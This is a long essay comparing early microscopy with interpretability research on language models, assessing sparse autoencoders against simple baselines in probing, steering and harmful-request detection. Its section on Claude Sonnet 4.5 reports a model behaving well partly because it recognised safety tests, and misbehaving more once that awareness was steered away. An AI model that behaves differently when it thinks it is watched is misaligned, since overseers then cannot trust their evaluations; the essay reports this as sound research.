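This was a null control. If meat alone produced worms, removing the flies while keeping everything else the same should have made no difference. Researchers use the same logic when they compare a trained network with an untrained copy, where the missing factor is training instead of flies.

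A control can fail if it doesn't remove what the experimenter thinks it removes. In 1745 the English priest John Needham briefly boiled broth to kill anything living in it, sealed the flasks, and found microbes a few days later. He took this as evidence for spontaneous generation, but he had not boiled the broth long enough. A good control on one question also doesn't settle the next one. In the book that reported his flask experiments, Redi remained open to the idea that trees produce the insects that emerge from galls on their leaves.

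### Globules and little men

Some early microscopists saw things that were not there. In 1823 the French zoologist Henri Milne-Edwards reported that globules of about the same size made up all the main tissues of animals. Wilk reports in *Reconstructing the History of the Globule Hypothesis* that some historians attribute such globules to faults in the lenses. A simple lens bends light of different colours by different amounts, and it focuses light passing through its edge at a different point from light passing through its centre. Tiny details can therefore look like blurred discs with rings around them.

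The British amateur microscopist Joseph Jackson Lister reduced both faults. He combined two kinds of glass so that red and blue light came to the same focus (Hektoen International, 2023). In 1827 he and the physician Thomas Hodgkin published what they saw through the improved lenses. They described the shape of red blood cells and found no globules in muscle or other tissues where earlier observers had reported them.

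Olah and Jermyn could fairly reply that globules would never have passed their "signal of structure" test, because a lens can easily produce little round shapes. But capable anatomists believed in the globules. A microscopist could have looked at finely ground glass through the same lens he used for muscle. If the glass had also seemed to consist of globules, he would have had good reason to suspect the lens.

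Other errors came from what observers expected to see. Many naturalists believed in preformation, the theory that an embryo exists fully formed from the start and only has to grow, and some microscopists reported tiny people crouching in semen. The most famous drawing of one, by Nicolaas Hartsoeker in 1694, shows what he supposed a better microscope might reveal. According to *Antoni van Leeuwenhoek 1723–2023*, Leeuwenhoek insisted that sperm alone formed the embryo and that the mother only nourished it. The theory of preformation became much harder to defend in the 1740s, when Abraham Trembley cut up freshwater polyps and the pieces grew into whole animals. It is hard to see how each piece could have contained its own miniature.

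Lane thinks reports of little men and similar errors undermined the credibility of microscopy in general, and helped persuade later scientists that Leeuwenhoek could not have seen anything as small as bacteria. Some doubts survived until after 1981, when Brian Ford found Leeuwenhoek's original specimens in the Royal Society's library. Ford photographed them through one of Leeuwenhoek's surviving microscopes and could make out details smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre.

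### The long wait for uses

Matthias Schleiden and Theodor Schwann set out the cell theory, which holds that all plants and animals consist of cells, in 1838 and 1839, more than 170 years after *Micrographia*. In 1876, two centuries after Leeuwenhoek's long letter, Robert Koch showed that a bacterium causes anthrax. Others had suggested a link between microbes and disease within a few years of the discovery of microbes, but Leeuwenhoek was still denying it in 1722.

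If a strict baseline requirement in 1677 had demanded that Leeuwenhoek's microscope purify water better than a filter or diagnose fevers better than a physician, he would have earned no credit in his lifetime for one of the great discoveries in biology. Doctors did apply a practical standard. Bath Medical Museum's *I hear of none that makes any other Use of that Instrument* lists reasons why eighteenth-century physicians ignored microscopes, including a belief that such studies distracted them from observing patients. That was a reasonable view of the instrument's immediate value, but they were badly wrong in also believing that the microscopic world had no logical relationship to the visible one.

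Early biologists therefore did not compete on tasks, but the best of them devised controls almost as soon as they had something to check. Microscopy suffered when others did without controls. This history supports excusing descriptive findings from rival-method baselines, but not from null controls.

Leeuwenhoek's case also offers little support for patience as a strategy. A commenter on an online forum compared mechanistic interpretability to his early experiments, which the commenter thought were not especially accurate or informative but were necessary for the more sophisticated biology that followed. Lane's account suggests almost the reverse. Leeuwenhoek's observations were remarkably accurate, but scientists forgot most of them and made the same discoveries again in the nineteenth century with little reference to him, partly because he had refused to teach others how he worked.

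The delay also depended on the instruments. Karl Vierordt published a method for counting blood cells in 1852, only twenty-five years after Hodgkin and Lister described them properly. If interpretability resembles early biology in this respect, better instruments may shorten the delay more than additional observations would.

### Are features like cells?

In the same exchange, another commenter asked what the equivalent of Leeuwenhoek's tiny organisms would be. The first commenter suggested features. The second replied that a cell is special because it reproduces. Mould in food turns some of the food into more mould, so something very small can have large effects. Networks contain many small structures, but the second commenter doubted that interpretability researchers had found any with this kind of influence. The first agreed that this was doubtful for now, and thought it was too early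 to tell.

Hooke could not have passed this test either, because his cork cells were dead and did nothing. He had found the right unit long before anyone could show why it mattered, so demanding proof of its importance would have been premature.

Hooke had one advantage over a researcher who finds features with an SAE. Anyone with a good enough microscope could count the cells in a piece of cork and get about the same number. But the number of features an SAE finds depends on the dictionary size the researcher chooses beforehand, and a larger dictionary often splits one feature into several.

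This is part of a wider difference between lenses and SAEs. An SAE learns its dictionary from the activations it is used to study, whereas a lens is not ground to fit each specimen. SAE training also favors describing those activations with few features, so the features are sparse partly because researchers trained for sparsity. Lister could also improve his lenses using a theory of how glass bends light, and check them on objects whose shape he knew. Researchers have no comparable theory of how SAEs distort what they find.

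On this point the comparison favours the critics of loose descriptive work, because an instrument that learns, as an SAE does, needs more checking than one that doesn't. The obvious check is to use the same kind of SAE on an untrained network. Success on a task can be further evidence that a feature is real, but outperforming a prompt would not show that the SAE had divided the network into the right parts.

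### Copies, histories and deadlines

The Royal Society took three meetings to repeat one observation because the water, the lens and the age of the pepper all mattered. A researcher with a network's weights can rerun the network on the same text and get practically the same activations. She can switch off one component, see what changes, and switch it back on. She can also make an untrained copy of the network in seconds for comparison, whereas Hooke could not grow a piece of cork that was identical except that it had no cells.

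The case for requiring controls is stronger when they are easy to run. Redi ran his with eight flasks and some mesh, so a team with a modern computer has little excuse for omitting them.

Researchers can also save copies of a network throughout its training. Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote *Mechanistic?*, thinks they should use these copies more. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she writes that Europeans once thought a nesting bird was honoured to host a cuckoo's egg. Someone who knows how cuckoos evolved would see that the bird is being exploited. Saphra argues that without knowing how something developed, it is hard to distinguish "a pleasing story from a useful analysis".

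A component in a finished network might be left over from a stage of training when it was useful, like the human tailbone, or it might be a side effect of training that never did anything. Saphra describes an experiment in which she and her co-authors repeatedly trained text classifiers from different random starting points. The classifiers fell into clusters that handled unfamiliar examples differently. This suggested that training could get stuck in different solutions, but the classifiers in the worse cluster might just have been moving more slowly towards the better one. The team checked several stages of training and found that classifiers near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it over time, although some others moved to the better cluster.

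She doesn't demand a training history for every claim. Researchers can establish from the finished network alone that a neuron responds to a particular property, but not what the neuron is for, because even a purpose that seems obvious can be wrong. She jokes that ancient people could already tell that eyes see, hearts pump blood and brains are refrigerators. Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood.

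Biologists had no convincing account of how species arose until Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, and they still have to reconstruct most of that history from fossils and living relatives. Descriptive researchers who study neural networks have the advantage of a complete record of training, and their critics can reasonably ask them to check their claims against it as well.

A less welcome difference is that developers replace their models every few months. The bacteria in a Delft canal today are much like those that Leeuwenhoek saw, so a good description of them was still true when biologists needed it. A map of one language model's features may be out of date before anyone else has checked it. This strengthens the case for wanting results early, at least for findings about a single model. It matters much less for findings that recur across many models, such as the induction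 heads that help a network continue a repeated pattern. Task results can also go out of date, since a method that beats prompting on one model may do worse than prompting on the next.

The critics' case is strongest on timing, as the long gap between Newton's laws and the first satellite already suggested. The history of microscopy can't reliably predict how long a discovery now takes to become useful, because researchers can share their methods and data immediately. But it does show that a correct and important observation can come far too early to help anyone.

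### What neuroscience methods found in a chip

Nobody in the seventeenth century could look up the true structure of a cell to check Hooke's drawing. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, chose an object that allowed such a check, the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors that powered early computers such as the Apple I. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed every connection, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all of it while it started up the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

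Jonas and Kording also knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like, because universities teach it to undergraduates. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, and moves on to the next. An instruction might be to add two numbers held in small stores called registers. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to see how close they would come to this account.

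| Method | What they found | What was wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several distinct "types" | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Disabling transistors one at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and a smaller number stopped only one | No transistor is specialised for a game |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few responded strongly to particular levels of brightness | The strongly responding examples had no direct role in setting brightness |
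| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms much like those in brains | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether past activity in one region helps to predict another | Correctly, that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic | In *Pitfall*, the method missed the influence in the other direction |
| Reducing all the activity to six underlying patterns | Some patterns followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Nothing about how the chip processes instructions |

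Anyone who repeated the analysis would find most of these patterns again. Jonas and Kording used a shuffling test, a kind of null control, to confirm that the transistors did not act independently. The problem was interpretation, since a transistor can be more active when the latest pixel is bright without representing brightness. A null control can show that a pattern is more than noise, but not what explains it.

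A task can mislead people in the same way. Suppose a manufacturer wanted a console that would run *Space Invaders* but not *Donkey Kong*. Disabling one of the transistors that only *Donkey Kong* needed would work, and might well work better than the alternatives. The "Donkey Kong transistor" would then count as a success under a strict baseline requirement, although Jonas and Kording doubt that such results would carry over to other games.

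"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" recommends that neuroscientists first try their methods on artificial systems whose workings they know. Interpretability researchers can do the same with a small network built to carry out a known calculation. This directly tests whether an explanation is right, which a null control or a comparison with another method does not.

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from chips to brains, and the same caution applies to neural networks. They also think that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one kind of sum. Interpretability researchers have more freedom because they can write whatever inputs they like. If their method fails on a small network with a known design, they have good reason to distrust what it finds in a large one. Even if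 it succeeds, the large network may work in ways that nobody thought to build into the small one.

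## Sparse autoencoders and the argument that untested methods wasted years

Between late 2023 and early 2025, researchers put much of the field's effort into sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which they mostly compared with other SAEs. When several groups compared SAEs with simpler methods in 2025, the SAEs usually performed worse. Critics conclude that researchers should have made these comparisons first, which would have saved the field a lot of work. Whether the critics are right depends on what the early scores measured, how fair the later tests were, and whether anyone could have run them sooner.

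### How researchers scored SAEs

An SAE approximates a model's activations *h* with a weighted sum of features, *ĥ*. In 2023 and 2024 researchers judged SAEs mainly by their reconstruction error and sparsity. The *reconstruction error* is the average squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*. The sparsity, or *L0*, is the average number of features active on a token. An SAE can usually reduce its error by activating more features, so researchers plotted error against L0 and considered a new design better if its error was lower at the same L0.

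They often replaced the squared distance with a measure of damage to the model. The researcher swaps *ĥ* for *h*, lets the model carry on, and records its *loss*, which rises as its predictions of the next token get worse. She then compares this with the loss after deleting the activations altogether:

loss recovered = (loss with deletion − loss with SAE) / (loss with deletion − normal loss)

Suppose a model's normal loss is 2.0, deleting a layer's activations raises it to 10.0, and replacing them with the SAE's reconstruction raises it to only 2.4. The SAE then recovers 7.6 of the 8.0 increase, or 95%. But deleting a whole layer's activations damages a model so badly that even a fairly poor SAE gets a high score by comparison.

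*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) lists eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them.

A lower reconstruction error did not show that an SAE was more useful. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers could not check an SAE's features against one. They measured reconstruction error instead, which treats all lost information alike. Suppose the direction separating harmful requests from harmless ones accounts for 0.5% of the variation in a model's activations. One SAE loses only that direction, so its error is 0.5%. Another keeps that direction but loses 5% of the variation, spread over other directions. The first SAE has the lower error even though it is useless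 for detecting harmful requests.

L0 has a similar weakness. Ten features each active on a tenth of all tokens add as much to it as one feature active on every token. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that two popular SAE designs had features that were active on a large share of tokens and often made no sense to a reader. They changed the penalty to discourage such features and largely got rid of them, but reconstruction error rose slightly, so the SAE did slightly worse on the usual score.

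Researchers also had language models label the features and checked how well the labels predicted when each feature was active. The average of these scores can mislead too. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which most features each detect one particular pair of words, while a small remainder reconstructs the activations. For a network with 768 numbers per token, an SAE with 16,000 features would need only 768 features for the reconstruction, and the other 95% could have perfect labels while contributing almost nothing to it.

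Kantamneni and colleagues later found that probes on the newer designs did slightly better than probes on the older ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same paper, they warn that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

### Harmful requests in disguise

Smith's team reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with a task as hard as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. The team looked for a task that other people cared about, that had an objective score, and where SAEs might have an advantage. It chose detecting whether a user wants something harmful, including when the request contains a *jailbreak*, text meant to trick a model into breaking its rules.

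The team expected SAEs to help with unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activations, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe restricted to a few SAE features should be less able to do this. If those features stood for concepts such as danger or violence, the probe should still work when the wording changed.

The researchers trained probes on 4,046 prompts, using the nine-billion-parameter chat version of Google's Gemma 2. Some prompts were harmful requests with jailbreaks attached. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a nasty sentence. For the main test, they used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and ways of making harmless prompts look harmful that were not in the training data.

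They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about twenty features fit it and did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

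The team also trained linear probes on the rebuilt activations *ĥ*. With the original SAE, the probes scored only 0.002 lower than probes on *h* for familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. The SAE had discarded information that mattered mostly for unfamiliar prompts, and its average reconstruction error did not show this.

SAEs did help in one way, by revealing a spurious difference between the datasets. One of the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this difference and others like it before running the comparison, so the SAE may have contributed to the near-perfect score of the linear probe that outperformed it.

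In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority. It speculated that the field had "somewhat" over-invested in SAEs and that they were unlikely to transform interpretability. It cited negative results from other groups as well as its own result, which it did not consider sufficient reason for the change by itself.

### A hundred and thirteen datasets

A single task might suit SAEs badly, but Kantamneni and colleagues tested them on 113. The senior author was Neel Nanda, the head of the DeepMind team. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, correct answers to science questions, and athletes who play basketball. The researchers ran the main experiments on Gemma 2 and repeated the core ones on Meta's Llama 3.1. They compared the SAE probes with five standard methods, from logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe) to small neural networks.

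They imagined someone who tries every method she has, keeps the one that scores best on a validation set, and then uses it on new data. They compared her results with and without SAE probes among her options. In ordinary conditions, she would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and having SAE probes available would slightly lower her average score. An extra option can lower her score because the method that scores best on the validation set is sometimes not the best on new data.

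SAEs have little chance to prove useful under ordinary conditions, so the researchers made the task harder. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one of the two answers as rare as one in twenty, and flipped up to half of the training labels at random. None of these changes gave SAE probes a meaningful advantage on average. The researchers also changed the kind of text between training and testing on eight datasets, and the SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

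One of these failures also showed that a feature's label was too broad. The feature, labeled "mentions of living rooms", identified English sentences containing "living room" with a score of 0.99, but the score fell to 0.64 when the team translated the sentences into French. The team then tried the phrase in fifteen other languages, and the feature was more active on the English than on any of them. It detected an English phrase rather than the concept its label suggested. Anyone could have found this out by testing the label on French text, without comparing methods.

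The results contradicted an earlier finding from Anthropic, whose researchers reported in October 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset. They had recorded each feature's highest value in the prompt and, to make the comparison fair, had done the same with each number in the raw activations. But single numbers in raw activations usually mean little by themselves, and Kantamneni's team found that probes on their highest values worked poorly, so the SAE probes had been compared with a weak baseline.

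Kantamneni's team reproduced the illusion of an SAE advantage. When both used only the last token of each prompt, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When only the SAE probes could use the whole prompt, they won on 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% after the team added a baseline probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

The same paper describes two dataset flaws that were first found with SAEs. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, one feature separated the two fairly well but responded mainly to punctuation, because the AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another feature repeatedly failed to match the labels, and many of the labels were wrong. The team later showed that logistic regression could reveal both problems, so the SAE was not the only tool that could find them. But a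 dataset flaw is easier to find with a second method once the first has shown where to look, and the experiment does not show how often someone using only logistic regression would have thought to look there.

### AxBench

SAEs might still have been better at changing a model's behaviour than at reading its activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses. It took 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in a small Gemma 2 model and two in the version with nine billion weights. The concepts came from the labels of existing SAE features, so each concept was supposed to have a matching SAE feature. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, including difficult cases where a word appeared in another sense.

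To test steering, the researchers gave the model ordinary instructions and used each method to try to insert the concept into its answers. Another language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an answer that keeps mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question gets no credit.

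| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own new method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
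| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

SAE features did far worse than word counts at detecting concepts. But most of the gap disappeared when the researchers used their labelled examples to find the best feature for each concept instead of relying on the existing labels. The SAEs often had a suitable feature with the wrong label. Wu and colleagues accept that poor automatic labels explain at least part of the result.

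Better feature selection did not improve the SAEs' steering, but many other methods also steered poorly. Adding the difference between average activations, the simplest kind of steering vector, scored about a quarter as much as prompting, and the linear probes that did so well at detection steered worse than the SAEs. If this benchmark is a reason to drop SAEs, it is also a reason to doubt most other ways of steering a model through its internals. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) has since reported better results for SAEs, with scores close to LoRA's when features are chosen and labelled with supervision, though LoRA scored well below prompting in the original test.

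### The model that noticed the tests

The DeepMind team's favourite example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved perfectly on tests partly because it recognised them as tests. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team writes that after all the field's work on SAEs, the best way to suppress this awareness was a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

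Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, its report on the model's safety tests, describes how researchers tried fourteen directions in the model's activations. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The researchers computed the other four from pairs of prompts, for instance by subtracting the activations on "The following is a real scenario" from those on "The following is a fictional scenario". They then pushed the model away from each direction in turn while it answered 100 prompts that gave it a chance to misbehave.

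Without steering, Claude mentioned that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Steering against any of the fourteen directions made it mention tests less often. Steering against some of them also made it misbehave in up to 8% or 9% of cases, though the rate for most directions was between 0% and 5%. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with ten random SAE features. These reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misbehaviour, so the effect did not come merely from disturbing the model.

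The experiment did not test whether SAEs or contrasting prompts work better. The researchers adjusted the steering strengths by hand and scaled the SAE features, but not the other vectors, to a standard length. The text of their report does not rank one kind above the other. In a second experiment, with 50 longer scenarios, they singled out the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content and the vector for fictional scenarios, each of which made several kinds of bad behaviour more common.

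The evidence therefore supports the DeepMind team's statement that SAEs did not beat steering vectors, but not a stronger claim that SAEs clearly lost. A tie still counts against the SAE as a steering tool, because making a steering vector from two short sentences takes almost no compute, while training an SAE on a large model takes a lot.

Anthropic's researchers also used SAEs to find what had changed during training without having to guess in advance. They found four of the ten features by looking for those that became more active on such tests as training went on. They could have guessed this change anyway, since Claude wrote in most of its answers that it suspected a test. The method would matter more with a model that recognized tests but didn't mention it.

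The effect of steering also varied. On prompts about financial crimes, none of the directions produced misbehaviour. Tim Hua, who was working on a similar project, notes that Anthropic used both kinds of vector again on its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5. The vectors made the model talk less about tests but had little effect on how often it misbehaved. He suspects that a change in training had made its behaviour depend less on whether it thought it was being tested. So if a steering vector beats other methods on one model, that is only weak evidence that it will do so on the next.

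### The verdicts

In December 2025 Nanda's team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" in its SAE research, which had taken up much of 2024, and that it could have progressed much faster by using proxy tasks. The team had hoped that SAEs would give an interpretable account of any activation. It felt that it had learned little about whether they could in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's SAE paper of October 2023. It had shown that SAEs still worked on larger models and had improved their scores, but it could not infer from a lower error what SAEs could do.

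By contrast, it learned a lot from the tests on harmful intent and from similar failures at *unlearning*, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model. It doubts that, without such tasks, it could have confidently decided to reduce its SAE work. It concluded that SAEs had not proved useful enough to justify so much investment, though not that they were useless.

Others were harsher. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) wrote in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of effort had "failed to provide insight into AI behavior". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had been sceptical for much longer, and replied to the DeepMind retrospective that the outcome had been "entirely foreseeable".

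The article concludes more than the SAE results support. Its newsletter edition says DeepMind gave lower priority to mechanistic interpretability as a whole, while the version on the AI Frontiers website correctly mentions only SAEs, because Smith's team planned to move to other interpretability research, such as comparing versions of a model and studying models trained to reason at length. Four months after the article appeared, Anthropic's researchers used internal directions to show that some of Claude's good behaviour depended on recognising tests, which is an insight into AI behaviour by any ordinary standard.

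Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, had made a more specific complaint before SAEs became popular. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of posts from early 2023, he argued that researchers relied too much on intuition and hand-picked examples, and should judge their methods by whether they helped engineers with real problems. When Anthropic published SAE features from one of its large models in May 2024, he objected that the company had again offered striking examples without showing that SAEs outperformed existing tools at any useful task. He worried that such work might do more for the company's reputation than for safety. Nanda's team lists him among those who had made its points earlier.

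### Whether anyone could have known sooner

Casper's posts show that the argument for testing was available in time, and most of the materials needed for testing were also available. Researchers had used linear probes on neural networks since 2016. Collections of harmful requests, well-known jailbreaks and simple steering vectors existed by the end of 2023.

Good SAEs for a capable public model were harder to get. Smith's, Kantamneni's and Wu's teams all relied on Gemma Scope, a large set of SAEs that DeepMind released in the summer of 2024. *AxBench* appeared about half a year later, in January 2025. Researchers outside the big companies could hardly have run tests on that scale much sooner, and some of the work that DeepMind regrets made those tests possible. DeepMind and Anthropic had their own SAEs earlier and could have saved more time. But DeepMind published its negative results only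 seventeen months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, so "wasted years" is an exaggeration if it refers to SAEs.

Earlier tests might also have given the wrong answer. In April 2024, *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, 2024) reported the kind of comparison that critics wanted. Nanda and Arthur Conmy took an existing steering vector for anger in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and found a single SAE feature that gave a better trade-off. SHIFT, the SAE method for removing gender from a classifier of biographies, also looked good until Sam Marks learned that deleting gendered words worked about as well. Anthropic then reported a favourable result on probing. Kantamneni's team had published more encouraging results a few months before its paper, and described the final ones as "substantially more negative".

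SAEs would thus have met a strict baseline requirement several times in 2024, which might even have attracted more people to them. The 2025 tests were more reliable because they covered many tasks and the researchers worked as hard on the baselines as on the SAEs. Merely requiring a method to beat a baseline doesn't guarantee either of these conditions.

Even a reliable negative result is hard to interpret. After their experiment, Smith and colleagues were no longer sure that a perfect SAE should have won. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case a probe limited to a few features would do badly however good the features were. The SAE may also have learned the right concepts imprecisely or missed some of them. Or it may have represented accidental patterns as clearly as real ones, so that a sparse probe was no more likely to use the real ones. The team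 thinks several of these explanations are true at once, though some suggest improving SAEs and others suggest abandoning them.

For this reason it gives little weight to any one negative result and more to the overall pattern, since a major advance should have produced clear wins more easily. Nobody could have seen that pattern in early 2024, when there were hardly any tests. Kantamneni's team knew of only two earlier papers that reported SAEs failing on such tasks, both from the second half of 2024. Researchers could have started collecting this evidence sooner, but they would still have needed a dozen or so attempts before it meant much.

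### Exploration and the pursuit of a score

The SAE research that DeepMind's team regrets aimed to improve a metric chosen in advance, unlike the exploration that Olah and Jermyn defend. Its researchers made many rigorous comparisons, but only between SAEs. Olah and Jermyn had warned about misleading metrics in 2024, with an SAE metric as one example, so they identified this problem before most of the people who now cite SAEs against qualitative work.

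SAEs have held up best in exploratory uses. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still calls them a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, which means finding things in a model that nobody thought to look for. It recommends building a dataset and using a simpler method once there is a definite thing to study. Smith's team also wants future SAE researchers to spend much less time improving the trade-off between error and sparsity and more time finding out what SAEs get wrong.

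Exploratory research still bears some blame. People put so much work into SAEs because the features looked like the model's own concepts, an impression they formed largely by reading the texts that activated each feature most strongly. They could have tested this descriptive claim more severely without any rival method. Smith's team points out that anyone can type an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, and see that the features it activates often lack a clear explanation. A researcher could have translated "living room" into French in an afternoon. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's researchers had already tried their method on a copy of their one-layer model with random weights. Others could have repeated this check on larger models sooner, to see how many features depended on training.

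## Results that a baseline rule would have missed or misjudged

The SAE tests of 2025 show what researchers can lose by comparing methods too late. Relying on early comparisons also has risks. Researchers may drop a method that scored poorly only because it wasn't used well, or give a true finding no credit because it doesn't outperform another method. Defenders of exploratory work have examples of both, though some are weaker than they look.

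### The reply to AxBench

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues found that SAE features steered a model much less effectively than prompting or LoRA fine-tuning did. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the features' labels were at fault, because a language model had written them. They made new labels from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball".

For each feature, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it was active. If that share passed a threshold, they counted the feature as predicting a given tag for the post. They compared these predictions with the real tags, and a feature scored well if it was active on most posts with the tag and few others. They discarded tags with fewer than fifty posts and features with little direct effect on the model's output, and kept the fifty best remaining feature-tag pairs.

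They also tuned the steering more carefully. By their account, Wu's team had used one strength for all features, whereas they tried twenty strengths for each feature, with twenty instructions at each strength. They used some of the instructions to choose the best strength and the others to score it. They still used AxBench's overall score as the measure.

With these changes, SAE features came close to LoRA's score from the original benchmark, and on several forums they matched it. This was much better than the SAEs' AxBench result, but prompting still did better. In one successful case, the researchers amplified an "alcohol" feature and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and added a reminder to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5 out of 2. When they amplified a "China" feature and asked about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended Beijing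 and scored zero.

The reply doesn't overturn the first result, partly because it tested something easier. Wu's team fixed a list of concepts and asked every method to insert them. Jørgensen and Hansen searched for pairs that matched well, so their test left out concepts for which the SAE had no good feature. Their control suggests this selection mattered, because the features they selected steered better than random ones even with the old labels. Prompting also scored higher on the new tags than on the old labels, perhaps because the tags were simpler. LoRA might have improved too, but they reused its score from AxBench instead of running it again.

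The method also depends on labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary. Anyone with enough posts tagged "baseball" can directly compute a steering vector from them. Jørgensen and Hansen did not compare their features with such vectors. They did guard against over-tuning by choosing their settings on one layer and seven forums, then adding a second layer and four more forums. But they could not get the method to steer Llama 3.1 well.

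The reply mainly adds a descriptive finding. Features that the researchers had matched to a topic based on when they were active also pushed the model's answers towards that topic, and this remained largely true when they stopped filtering features by their effect on the output. Anyone who had taken the AxBench scores as proof that SAE features play no part in what the model writes would have been wrong.

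This would not count under a strict baseline requirement, since SAEs did worse than prompting in both papers. Jørgensen and Hansen would not dispute that prompting works better in practice. They call steering with features "controlled damage" and think it is less useful in products than in research, where it can confirm that a label is right.

### The board inside an Othello model

Some findings had no rival method to beat when they were published. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. The model never saw a board or the rules, yet 99.99% of the moves it predicted were legal. The researchers wanted to know whether it kept track of the board.

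In "Emergent World Representations", researchers trained probes to predict from an Othello model's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Small neural networks used as probes were wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% when the Othello model was untrained. The researchers then changed the activations so that the probe read a disc as the other colour, and the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no real game could produce. To rule out memorisation, they trained another model on data that left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its moves in those games were still almost always legal.

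The probe is useless for finding out what is on the board, because a short program can compute this from the moves without error. A strict baseline rule would therefore have rejected a finding that had passed a null control, a test of a simpler explanation and a causal intervention.

The first description was mistaken about how the model stored the board. Linear probes had failed on more than 20% of squares, which suggested that the model stored it in a complicated form. In 2023 Neel Nanda found that linear probes worked very well if they predicted whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. The model predicts moves for both players, so this is a natural way for it to represent the board. Nanda corrected the description by changing what the probes predicted, and a comparison with other ways of reading the board would not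 have prompted that change.

The Othello finding has mostly led to more interpretability research. For example, Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2024) tested SAEs on Othello and chess models because researchers know the true state of the board. They can therefore check how much of it the SAE features recover, which they can't do with ordinary text. So although Othello is good evidence that a strict rule can reject a true finding, it is weaker evidence that people outside the field would have lost anything.

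### Known and unknown names

Language models sometimes invent facts about people or things they have learned nothing about. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and colleagues used SAEs to study how this happens in Google's Gemma 2. They gave the model the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and found some features that were active on names it had learned facts about and others that were active on names it hadn't.

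Turning up an "unknown" feature made the chat model decline to answer questions about familiar names. Turning up a "known" feature made it invent answers about unfamiliar names when it would otherwise have declined. Steering with random features, as a control, had a much weaker effect. The SAEs came from the version of the model before chat training, so chat training had apparently reused an existing mechanism.

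The study did not show that these features prevent false answers better than an instruction to admit ignorance. But later work supports its description of them. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for declining to answer are active by default and features for familiar names suppress them.

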